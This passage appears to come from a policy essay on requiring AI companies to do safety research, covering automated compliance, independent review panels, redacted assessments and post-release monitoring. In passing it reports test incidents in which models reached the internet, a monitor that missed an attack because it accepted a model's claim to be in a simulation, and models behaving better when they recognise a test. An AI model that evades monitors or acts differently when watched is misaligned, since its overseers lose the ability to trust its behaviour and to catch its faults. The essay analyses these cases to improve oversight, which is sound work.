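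Regulators can become defensive too. An official whom the public blames for accepting a report with a missing chapter will ask for every chapter next time. An agency that has approved a model may be reluctant to learn that the approval was a mistake. Part of ARI's plan could also discourage discovery. If a company demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the government might require it of every company in the next cycle. A company that expected this might not look for better safeguards unless it thought its rivals would find them harder to adopt.

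### When a page costs almost nothing

AI will do much of the work of complying with a research duty. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect it to run standard evaluations, attack other models to find their weaknesses, file reports and correspond with regulators. They cite NEPA as an example of the burden this could relieve, since its impact statements cost between $250,000 and $2 million each. Automation would not remove some costs, such as the pay of human testers whose judgement the law requires, and it could not shorten a six-month wait required by law.

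They propose that some laws should take effect only once a tool can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an "automatability trigger". Their example is a law covering models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect once a tool could identify such models for no more than 10,000 dollars each, wrongly flagging at most 1 per cent of harmless models and missing at most 1 per cent of dangerous ones.

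Waiting for a tool with a known error rate might suit a duty to test, if lawmakers accept the risk that the danger arrives before the tool does. It is a poor fit for a duty to do research. To know that a tool misses only 1 per cent of dangerous models, somebody must already know what makes a model dangerous, and nobody can calculate how often a tool misses a kind of flaw that no one has thought of. A law that waited for such a tool would therefore require routine evaluations first and might never require exploratory experiments.

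If a program can write a 200-page report in an hour, the report's length also stops being evidence of effort. When people had to write every page, that length at least showed that a company had paid somebody to work on the report for weeks. The lower cost helps small companies, which can least afford compliance staff. But a regulator that still treated length as evidence of care would reward companies for pages that took little work to produce.

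O'Keefe and Frazier also imagine regulators' systems answering questions from companies' systems almost instantly. This would save time on routine matters, but it could also mean that one program writes a safety report, another approves it, and nobody with the power to delay a release reads it. They suggest treating companies more leniently if they use approved compliance software properly, but not if they manipulate it. But manipulation can be unintentional. Anthropic tested whether new automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the July incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

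The same technology also makes discovery easier. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, far more than people could have read. The first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others that were as bad or worse. A regulator should therefore welcome automation in the research itself, while asking for evidence beyond fluent text, such as a plan filed before the experiment, the raw results, and enough access for an outsider to rerun part of it.

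### The environmental arrangements applied to AI

In the environmental reviews that changed projects or produced new knowledge, outsiders set some of the questions. If AI safety research were required, a panel of independent scientists could choose a third of each company's projects. Such a panel might have spotted a gap that Anthropic admitted to in September. The company had never tested a model in a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The drawback is that the panel would know less about a company's unreleased models than the company's own researchers do, so those researchers would have to spend time on some badly informed questions.

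The most likely failure is that the panel's questions become a permanent list and companies train their models to do well on it. Replacing most of the questions each year would help, but the panel should keep a few so that readers can see whether a risk is growing. Outsiders can also miss problems. A partner company built the tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet, and it didn't notice the open connection either.

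Funding reviewers is easy, since a company could pay into a fund in advance and have no say in who receives the money. Giving them access is harder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but any of them could have left the project silently before agreeing to release its information. METR said it depends on good working relationships with companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant. Outside reviewers can therefore write defensively too. A legal right of access would make them less dependent on a company's goodwill.

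Wider access means more people could leak a secret, and a leak might help less careful developers catch up. This concern also makes heavy redaction the most likely failure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see extensive private evidence about how far AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A regulator could ask for the unredacted version and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

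AI companies' greatest advantage over highway departments is in monitoring. Before releasing a model, a company could forecast how often the model will, say, take a harmful action without permission. Six months later, the company could compare the forecast with a sample of real use, which its computers have already recorded. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, METR (2026) raised the problem that models may recognise a test and behave better in it than they otherwise would. A comparison with ordinary use could also reveal this difference.

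The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because the records contain people's conversations and companies' code. The most likely failure is a forecast too vague to be wrong, such as "harmful actions will remain rare", so the duty would have to require a number or a range. The results may arrive after the company has replaced the model, but they would still be useful for its successor.

Finally, the results must come while somebody can still act on them. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so useful research can continue after release, as it has at Glen Canyon Dam. If people can download the model, the research has to come before release. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and a rule tied to release dates would miss that period. For this reason, METR designed its four-company assessment to be repeated at intervals.

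Waiting for results delays a company, which matters more the closer its rivals are. The most likely failure is that managers receive a warning and carry on, as the dam's managers did when they skipped floods that their own rule called for. A law could prevent this by blocking any release after a serious finding. But companies would then have more to lose by reporting a flaw, and the research director in the example would go back to routine evaluations.

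One way to reduce this conflict is to impose the delay for the flaw itself, whoever finds it, but to make the delay much shorter if the company reports the flaw first. A flaw the company found might delay a release by two weeks, and one an outsider found might delay it by three months. The company would then have a reason to look before anyone else did. If outsiders lacked the money or access to find many flaws, the longer delay would be unlikely, and the company would do better not to look.
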